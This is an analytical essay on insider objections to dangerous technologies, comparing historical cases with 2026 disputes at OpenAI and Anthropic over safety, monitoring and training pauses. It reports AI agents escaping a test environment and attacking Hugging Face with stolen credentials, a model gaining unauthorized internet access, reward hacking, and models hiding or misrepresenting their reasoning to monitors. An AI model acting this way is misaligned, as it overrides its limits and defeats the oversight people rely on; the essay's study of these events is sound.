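Three dismissed OpenAI researchers later wrote that nearly 400 of the company's employees had signed a petition in July, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. If that petition was this statement, about a third of the signatures came from OpenAI employees.

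Unlike the lists of signatures that Szilard and the Google protesters collected, this one included a serving chief executive and the chief scientists of several rival companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement. Employees took little risk in signing something their bosses had signed, but they also put little pressure on those bosses, because the request was addressed to the US government. A company could agree that the world needed a way to slow AI development and continue without slowing down until one existed.

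Some signatories wanted more than this. Schulman commented that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation a "deadly race" that no single participant was willing to leave. The Franck committee had reasoned similarly in 1945, when its members also thought an international agreement was the best way out of a race. Unlike the committee, the AI researchers had leaders who publicly agreed with them, but their government was less interested. President Trump's meeting with technology executives in September produced a voluntary code of conduct.

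### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the attack. The report shocked Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, and he resigned on 8 September.

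Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He also wrote that people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press. He urged researchers to demand different conditions. He thought it might be necessary to take measures such as agreements between rival companies on the pace of development, or a temporary industry-wide ban on some kinds of advance.

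He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which drew on the *Wall Street Journal*. He found Anthropic's efforts sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people across a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

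Coxon's resignation mattered because of how many people noticed it and how his colleagues reacted, since Anthropic could easily do without one pretraining researcher. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million two days later, and *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as for Leike's resignation. Views do not measure agreement, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10 per cent, though accounts differ on whether he meant this decade or the next ten years. According to insider.gr's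 *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to find one.

Hubinger kept his job after saying publicly that his employer could not yet solve the central problem of its project. Thiokol's engineers were less free to speak, and Boisjoly's managers stamped his memo private.

Amodei then said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The essay came four days after the resignation, which suggests that Coxon affected its timing. He probably did not change Amodei's mind, because Amodei had signed the July statement and may already have been drafting the essay. The new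 element in September was Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

METR began that work at Anthropic in October. In November OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other organizations. The blogger thezvi welcomed them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise. Neither arrangement was what Coxon had asked for, because outside evaluators can report on a race without slowing it.

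### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and was responsible for the safety reports it publishes with its major models. He oversaw 12 of them and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI judges whether a model is too risky to release. In September he wrote on social media that the company was changing "significantly by the day" but that he did not know whether it was changing fast enough, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*. He left later that month.

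On 3 October he explained why in *The Atlantic*, under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* summarizes the essay. OpenAI's policy, which it calls iterative deployment, was to release a system, find the problems and then strengthen the safeguards. Robinson thought that this made failures inevitable, and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

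NASA had also learned by flying, and Robinson's argument is strongest if AI companies come to treat patched failures as NASA treated damaged O-rings. But there is a reasonable case for iterative deployment, because millions of users find faults that a laboratory would miss, and it may be better to find them while models are still too weak to do much damage. The Hugging Face attack fits neither argument well. The agents escaped during internal testing, so a slower public release would not have prevented it, though Robinson's demand for layers of protection would also have applied inside the company.

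An OpenAI spokesman answered, according to Voice of Sikkim, that the company was trying to keep its models' abilities within what it could control and secure, paused training or held back models when it needed to, and was improving security and monitoring. Robinson had also written that stronger incentives would have to come from outside the companies. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own.

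### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on ways to see what AI models are doing. OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Investigators had used these steps to reconstruct how the agents attacked Hugging Face. But some newer designs could reason for longer while writing down less, which might make them more powerful and much harder to monitor.

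The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article, which the *Hindustan Times* reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid the less visible designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni discussed it with a director and a senior executive, and said he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorized the two to talk. Korbak, meanwhile, worked with METR on its Hugging Face investigation, for which METR had hired Greenblatt. Korbak complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access.

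On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators saw that some of the three had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

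| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information and destroyed trust. The company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. |
| What they mishandled | It has not said in public. | They never received a written explanation. They deny sharing confidential information with outsiders or being the source for The Information. |
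| Use of Signal | It had not approved the app, but this was not the only reason. | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. |
| Talking to outside researchers | It already works with outside safety organizations and will continue. | This was part of their work, and they coordinated it with directors and top executives. |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | It had no problem with the access itself. | OpenAI told Wang this was why it fired her. She had asked the company to remove the access nearly a year before, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. |

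The two sides agree on some of the facts, including that staff used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, who also denies leaking anything to the press. They disagree about whether this broke the rules and whether it was the real reason. An AI company has good reason to protect its designs, and an employer that finds disappearing messages during a leak inquiry cannot check what its staff sent. But OpenAI has published no evidence, and its statement about Wang's email access is hard to reconcile with the reason she says it gave her.

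Both accounts could also be partly true. OpenAI may have punished a real breach that it would have overlooked in people who had not argued with their managers. Outsiders cannot test this because they do not know whether OpenAI dismissed other employees who used unapproved apps to discuss work.

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They argued that the dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked the company not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon its outside evaluators, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring. Korbak said that colleagues were already afraid to talk to third parties. The next day, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI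 repeated that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

Both sides seemed to agree that monitoring matters. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that preserving it would require a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and Wang wrote that the company's leaders claimed to agree strongly with the letter. OpenAI signed up outside evaluators in November, so the concern raised in the letter about them was at least partly wrong, or OpenAI responded to it. But employees who had watched three colleagues lose their jobs after talking to an outside researcher had reason to be careful even if they fully believed OpenAI's explanation, because it did not make clear what contact with outsiders was allowed.

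### The reports of November 2026

The dispute soon widened from how to monitor advanced models to whether to release them at all. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

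Her sources gave two technical reasons. Companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives a reward when it passes a test. More capable models have become better at earning the reward by cheating, including getting around safeguards. The second was the problem that had worried Balesni and Korbak. In internal tests, some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it that would satisfy human monitors. One researcher thought that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

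Two dozen sources is a lot for a story about confidential work, but they were anonymous and some worked outside the companies. Mills did not say how many employees held each view, so "many" could mean fifty people or a thousand. Nobody outside the companies could check the tests either. The report is good evidence of serious disagreement but weak evidence of what most of the staff thought.

Some of the people Mills spoke to feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow more work on security.

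There was also a debate about whether companies should keep their most powerful models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, because the agents responsible ran on unreleased models. An internal model can also speed up the research that produces its successor. A ban on public release would therefore address misuse by customers but leave the companies exposed to the dangers that most worried Coxon.

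Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. By then the companies had held back some of their work.

### Why the companies paused

| Announced in 2026 | What the company held back | Best-documented cause |
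|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: some training of its most advanced models | An incident, the attack on Hugging Face |
| Late September | OpenAI: most training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further incidents involving agents |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Precaution, according to Amodei |

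*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) both linked the August pause to the agents' escape in July. OpenAI moved resources into safety work. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused one type of training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August. No published account shows that staff asked for this pause, though Pachocki and hundreds of colleagues may well have favoured one, given what they had signed in July.

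The second pause also followed trouble with agents, although press accounts emphasized different events. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that an internal model had bypassed security measures and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Both events may have contributed. By late September OpenAI was also under public pressure after Coxon's resignation, but losing control of a model was enough to alert the company to a problem without it.

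OpenAI's own staff had a clearer role in the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra than in any other pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributed the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. According to Voice of Sikkim, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. These accounts are compatible if the researchers raised their concerns by reporting the test results, which was their job. Neither account mentions a petition or a threat to resign.

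Employees tested for the dangerous behaviour, the results reached people who could stop the release, and those people stopped it, which is roughly what Boeing's process failed to do with MCAS. The burden of proof also seems to have stayed with those who wanted to release the model, since nobody had to show that Astra would cause a disaster. OpenAI did not give up much else. It released another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, and Astra remained on OpenAI's own computers.

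Anthropic's delay is harder to explain, because Amodei denied that any incident had caused it. On 30 November he announced that pretraining of the next model, due to start in November, would wait until at least January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

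The Axios report cannot have prompted this decision, since Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the delay in that report. The earlier dissent might have contributed. In September Amodei had accepted most of Coxon's argument, and his alignment lead was saying that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. But no public account gives staff pressure as the reason.

Anthropic faced outside pressure both for and against the delay. It had listed its shares on 19 November in the largest stock market debut in history, and investors generally want new products. But Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made AI safety laws more likely, and a company that expects regulation may gain by showing that a delay is possible, especially if it hopes the law will impose the same delay on its rivals. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to The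 Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also introduced a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic could use a new frontier model to improve later ones, though he wanted Congress to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributed the gap between the two periods to commercial pressure, the same problem the July signatories had described. A company that waits three months while its rivals don't wait could fall behind them.

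A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems could exceed human abilities. Neither company agreed to end training, as some employees had demanded. Amodei wrote that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build it first and that safe AI was possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The company would review its progress on security in January and extend the delay if the progress was not good enough.

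## Whether objecting earlier works better

The objectors in these cases might have done better to speak up while the projects were still proposals. Thiokol's engineers advised against a launch the night before it, and the Chicago scientists finished their report ten days after the Interim Committee had recommended bombing Japan. There are two good reasons to think earlier objections might have worked better, one about technologies and the other about the people in charge of them.

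### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can prevent a technology from doing harm only if they know about the harm and can still change the technology. When a technology is new, they can change it easily but have little idea what it will do. By the time they have seen what it does, it is hard to change because too many people depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this to "constituencies that have accreted around the technology with interests in its continuance".

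The 737 MAX is an example of a safety change that would have been easier to make early. In 2012, Boeing could have made MCAS read two sensors with some extra design work. It made that change after the crashes, while the plane was grounded for 20 months.

But the dilemma also explains why early objections are weak. An engineer who asks a company to drop a product at the proposal stage has no test results or accidents to point to, and the directors can fairly ask how she knows. If she waits until she has evidence, they may no longer be willing to act on it. Collingridge advised favouring technologies whose mistakes people can find and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, discuss his work in connection with incrementalism, the idea that decision-makers should proceed by small steps. An insider who follows this advice would ask early for something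 modest, such as a second sensor or a clause that lets the company withdraw from a contract.

### Escalation of commitment

One reason to object early is that managers may become more attached to a project when it goes badly, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Staw (1976) tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* with 240 business students playing a company's financial vice president. Half of them chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well over the next five years and others that it had done badly, and gave them all another $20 million to split between the two.

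Students who had made the first choice themselves and then heard that it had gone badly gave the same division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million on average. An even split would have been $10 million, so only the students whose own choice had failed favoured that division.

The usual explanation is self-justification. Whyte (1993) summarizes it this way: people need to prove to themselves and others that they are competent, so they put more into a failing project in the hope that it will pay off. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, described how this can become a cycle in which each setback produces a larger commitment.

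The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists only two, both published since 2021. One had mixed results and the other failed. In McCain's (1986) experiment, 100 business students escalated at first and then cut back, and they escalated less when they had other investments to choose from. The effect may therefore be real but temporary.

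If this effect is real, an objection should go to someone who did not start the project. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) studied a working organization instead of students and found conditional support for giving the later decisions to different people. The students in Staw's experiment faced a visible failure, which many managers of dangerous projects do not. Until October 2018 the MAX was selling well and had not crashed, so Boeing's managers had no failure to justify.

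### The hydrogen bomb advice of October 1949

The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb failed to stop it, which suggests that timing was not the main problem. They objected before anyone knew how to build the weapon, and they were official advisers whose opinion the government had requested.

A hydrogen bomb gets most of its power from fusing light atoms, whereas the bombs of 1945 split heavy ones. The plan in 1949 was to use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. More deuterium would give a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the power of the "Super", as physicists called it, was what a plane or ship could carry.

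Few of the scientists had kept the same opinion of the Super throughout. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that Oppenheimer and Fermi had supported it during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and accepted a slow research effort by 1947. By then both sat on the General Advisory Committee, a group of nine scientists and engineers that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and Oppenheimer chaired the committee.

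In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Teller, Lawrence and the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez then campaigned for an all-out effort to build the Super. On 17 October Senator McMahon warned the AEC of "fatal consequences" if the Soviets got it first. The AEC asked its nine advisers whether to make the effort, and eight of them met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The ninth, Seaborg, was in Europe but had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should not make it.

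The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that no member would endorse an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only exploding one would show whether a design worked. They wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to increase its output of fissionable material and develop smaller atomic bombs for the battlefield instead. They all hoped the world could avoid the Super, but disagreed about whether the United States should give it up unconditionally.

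| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley, Oppenheimer | Fermi, Rabi |
| Advice | Never build it | Do not start, and invite other nations to pledge the same |
| Moral reason | It could become "a weapon of genocide", because it would kill vast numbers of civilians | It was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" |
| If the Soviets built one | Atomic bombs would be an effective reprisal, and an American Super would not deter them from trying | Atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate, and the United States would probably detect a Soviet test |
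| What renouncing it might achieve | An example that put "some limitations on the totality of war" | An agreement that could begin without inspectors |

James Conant, the president of Harvard, led the opposition, and Oppenheimer later said that Conant had influenced him. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed a statement saying that nobody should ever produce it.

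The committee also doubted that the Super was worth the resources it would take. In December, Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, compared it with atomic bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys 1,000^(2/3), or 100 times, the area. Few targets were that large, and he thought 30 atomic bombs could probably destroy any realistic one. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs. It would also need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and the reactors making the tritium could have made the material for four more. A Super would therefore use the equivalent of eight atomic bombs to replace 30. After accounting for the other time and effort required, DuBridge judged the Super only two to three times more efficient for the area destroyed.

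The AEC's five commissioners split three to two against the Super. Lilienthal (1949) sent their views to Truman that November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. In line with Collingridge's argument, Henry Smyth, the physicist among them, wrote that a decision not to build the weapon was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, so the president could refuse now and reconsider later.

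### Truman's decision and the Soviet test

Supporters of the Super answered the committee point by point. McMahon told Truman that he saw no moral difference between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not. Commissioner Lewis Strauss used the advisers' own history against them. In Atomic Archive's *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he recalled that scientists had described the first atomic bomb in much the same terms, and Galison and Bernstein note that he also reminded Truman that some of the committee had urged work on the Super before Hiroshima. A Pentagon official could not see why there was "so much fuss" about speeding up work the committee had accepted for almost three years. Boisjoly's objection in 1986 had the same weakness,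 because he too had accepted the fault in earlier reviews.

Truman asked three officials to advise him on the hydrogen bomb: Lilienthal, who chaired the AEC, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson supported the weapon and Lilienthal opposed it. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and came away unconvinced. "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" he asked an associate. On 31 January 1950 the three recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman approved this in a seven-minute meeting. *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) said publicly that the AEC would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including this one, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

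Officially, Truman's January decision was only to find out whether the weapon was possible. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to state that Truman was putting off any decision on production, but dropped this when Johnson objected. In their own paper, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the officials raised the question of whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the larger decisions. It did so almost immediately. On 10 March Truman secretly approved preparations for production, though nobody knew whether the bomb would work. Galison and Bernstein attribute this partly to the news that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. In his *Statement by the President Regarding a Request for Supplemental Appropriations* (1950), Truman asked Congress in July for $260 million for new plants to carry out the January order.

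Without the Soviet test, there would probably have been no proposal for an all-out effort, and the committee would have had little reason to object. But the test also gave supporters of the weapon an argument that the objectors never fully answered. Strauss asked Smyth in writing whether the Soviets could build a Super, whether they might, and whether America could then do without one. Smyth answered yes to the first two questions and "I don't know" to the third.

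The advisers therefore objected early in the weapon's development but late in the political process. They lost even though Truman didn't decide until three months after their report, and there was no design to abandon and very little money to write off. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision "virtually inevitable", given Truman's inclinations, his respect for Acheson and his worry about Congress and the public. Smyth's argument that a refusal was easy to reverse probably carried little weight with people who thought the Soviets might use the delay to get ahead.

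### The 1951 design

During 1950 the objectors' technical doubts proved right. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the deuterium in the planned design would not keep burning. In March 1951, Ulam and Teller proposed using the radiation from an atomic bomb to squeeze the hydrogen fuel to a very high density, whereas earlier designs had relied on making it extremely hot. The new bomb looked practical and fairly cheap.

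Opposition among the scientists weakened. By Teller's account, Oppenheimer warmly supported the new design at a meeting in Princeton that June. In February 1950, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the Second World War, had refused to discuss the Super. He reluctantly began advising on it after the Korean War broke out that summer, and joined the effort after the new design appeared.

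At the 1954 hearing that ended his security clearance, Oppenheimer said the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He also doubted that the committee's 1949 report would have had the same tone if the committee had known then what it knew by early 1951.

This makes it harder to see the report as a moral stand, because if the Super was wrong because it would kill whole cities, a design that worked made it worse. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, when the lawyer questioning Oppenheimer asked whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme, he answered that it had opposed the programme itself. Most likely, he had relied on the moral and technical arguments together, and had less confidence in the moral one alone. Bethe's change of mind was more consistent than it looked, because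 he had always said that he would help if the Soviets might get the weapon first.

Other members hardly changed their views. When Conant's term on the committee ended in June 1952, he wrote in his diary of "a bad business now threatening to become really bad". That year Oppenheimer sat on a State Department panel that tried to stop the first full test. The panel found no support in Washington, and the United States carried out the test in November.

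Collingridge's dilemma does not quite describe this case, because the harm was obvious from the beginning. Anyone could work out how large an area the bomb would destroy. Physicists did not know whether it would work, and finding out helped the project. An early objection based on doubts about feasibility can lose its force in this way, so an objector is better off deciding in advance whether she would still object if the project succeeded.

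It is unclear whether the opposition slowed the hydrogen bomb. Time reported Teller's testimony that if people like Oppenheimer had given the work moral support from 1945, the country could have had the weapon about four years earlier. The director of Los Alamos struggled to recruit physicists in 1950, and blamed Oppenheimer, Bethe and others for their lack of enthusiasm. But the main obstacle was the lack of a workable design, and more physicists might have just spent more time on one that didn't work.

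Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory that Teller had lobbied for, concluded in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The weakest part of that advice was the majority's hope of setting an example. According to an editor's note to a 1954 essay by Bethe, the Soviets had begun their own thermonuclear programme by 1949, if not earlier. An American refusal could not have kept them from starting, though it might have affected how hard they worked at it. Fermi and Rabi's proposal depended less on Soviet goodwill, because the United States could have watched for a Soviet test and responded to one.

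### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1971 to 1975

Molecular biologists objected to their own experiments at an equally early stage, and succeeded. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described a planned experiment to a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Berg's group meant to make recombinant DNA, which combines pieces from different organisms, by joining the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. They would then put the result into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at the laboratory, telephoned Berg and asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg consulted colleagues, found that he could not rule out the danger, and put off adding the DNA to bacteria. The next year his group joined the two DNAs, but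 only in a test tube.

One phone call could settle the matter because Berg ran the laboratory and very few others could do the experiment. But in 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a much easier method, inserting genes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that June wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

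In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, among them Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers worldwide to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They also advised caution before inserting other animal DNA into bacteria, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

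About 150 people, mostly scientists, attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets or special rooms, along with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous microbes. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg were among the few who opposed the rules. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

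Berg later said that everyone observed the moratorium. No one has documented a breach, although few people were in a position to look for one. Britain's Medical Research Council told the laboratories it funded to stop the work.

Several conditions made the moratorium easy to keep. The people asking for restraint were the ones who would have done the experiments, and the head of a laboratory could postpone her own work without persuading a superior. The request covered only two kinds of experiment and would last only until a meeting a few months away. Cohen asked laboratories that wanted his plasmid to promise not to use it for the experiments that worried him. Biologists earn credit by publishing, so a scientist who broke the moratorium in secret would have gained little until she published the work. Most of them depended on public grants, which the NIH or its foreign counterparts could have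 withheld.

Nobody was waiting for a product, either. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, which was set up to sell products made with the technique, until April 1976. The next year, when several groups were racing to copy the gene for insulin, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The breach was minor, but it happened only after a market for such work had begun to appear.

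The biologists had less evidence of harm than any of the other objectors, and the danger turned out to be far smaller than they had feared. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, and Watson came to regret the letter. Critics can reasonably argue that early caution wasted researchers' time on an imaginary hazard. But Berg's committee claimed only that nobody knew whether the experiments were dangerous, and the delay it asked for lasted seven months. That is about as long a delay as such uncertainty can justify, and it is close to what Collingridge would recommend. The advisers who opposed the Super also faced uncertainty, but the majority asked the president to renounce the weapon for good.

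The Asilomar organizers also made agreement easier by leaving out harder subjects, including biological weapons and genetically altering people. Secret military programmes would not have joined a voluntary pause, and the Soviet Union was running a large biological weapons programme at the time.

### Lead times across the cases

The table gives the main objections in order of date. The results use the terms from the beginning of the report where they fit.

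| Objection | Date | Commitment point | Time between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb: Franck Report | 11 June 1945 | Interim Committee recommends use without warning, 1 June 1945 | 10 days after | Only recorded |
| Hydrogen bomb: advisers' report | 30 October 1949 | Truman's decision, 31 January 1950 | 3 months before | Only recorded |
| Recombinant DNA: Berg letter | July 1974 | Genentech founded, April 1976 | About 20 months before | Delayed, then changed in its terms |
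| Space shuttle: Ray's memos on the joint | January 1978 and January 1979 | First shuttle flight, April 1981 | About 3 and 2 years before | Only recorded |
| Space shuttle: Boisjoly's memo | 31 July 1985 | Challenger launch, 28 January 1986 | 6 months before | Small repair team, flights continued |
| Space shuttle: Thiokol's teleconference | 27 January 1986 | Challenger launch, 28 January 1986 | About 15 hours before | On hold for part of the evening, then launched |
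| 737 MAX: email about the single sensor | 17 December 2015 | FAA certification, March 2017 | 15 months before | Only recorded |
| Google: letter on Project Maven | By April 2018 | Google joins Maven, September 2017 | About 7 months after | Contract not renewed |
| Instagram Kids: Haugen's documents | 14 September 2021 | Public launch, never reached | Before | Stopped |
| Google: letter on classified work | 27 April 2026 | Contract signed within days | Days before | Only recorded |
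| OpenAI: researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Public release, not reached | Before | Release shelved |

The July 2026 statement by AI employees and the resignations that followed are not included here because they concerned the pace of a whole industry, which has no single commitment point.

The table shows that objecting early does not guarantee success. Five of the objections came at least three months before the commitment point, and of those only the biologists' succeeded. Leon Ray warned NASA about the joint two to three years before a shuttle flew, when a redesign would have cost far less than it did in 1986. The Maven letter came late, but Google still gave up the contract.

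But these comparisons depend a lot on which event counts as the commitment point. If Boeing committed itself with its December 2011 promise to Southwest about simulator training, the engineer's email came four years after that point. If the commitment on Maven would have been a renewal in March 2019, the Google staff objected 11 months before it. With these dates, both cases support the claim that early objections do better. Either set of dates is reasonable, and it is easier to choose between them once the result is known.

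Eleven rows are also too few to separate the effect of timing from other differences. The biologists objected early, but they also controlled their own laboratories, faced no military rival and worked in the open. The table cannot show which of these mattered most. It also leaves out objections that leaders quietly acted on, which are the cases most likely to support objecting early.

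## Secrecy and what insiders are able to judge

The biologists who paused their recombinant DNA experiments worked in the open, and Pollack could telephone Berg with his doubts. An engineer on a secret project may not know enough to have doubts, and if she does have them, the rules may forbid her to discuss them with anyone.

### What Manhattan Project workers could know

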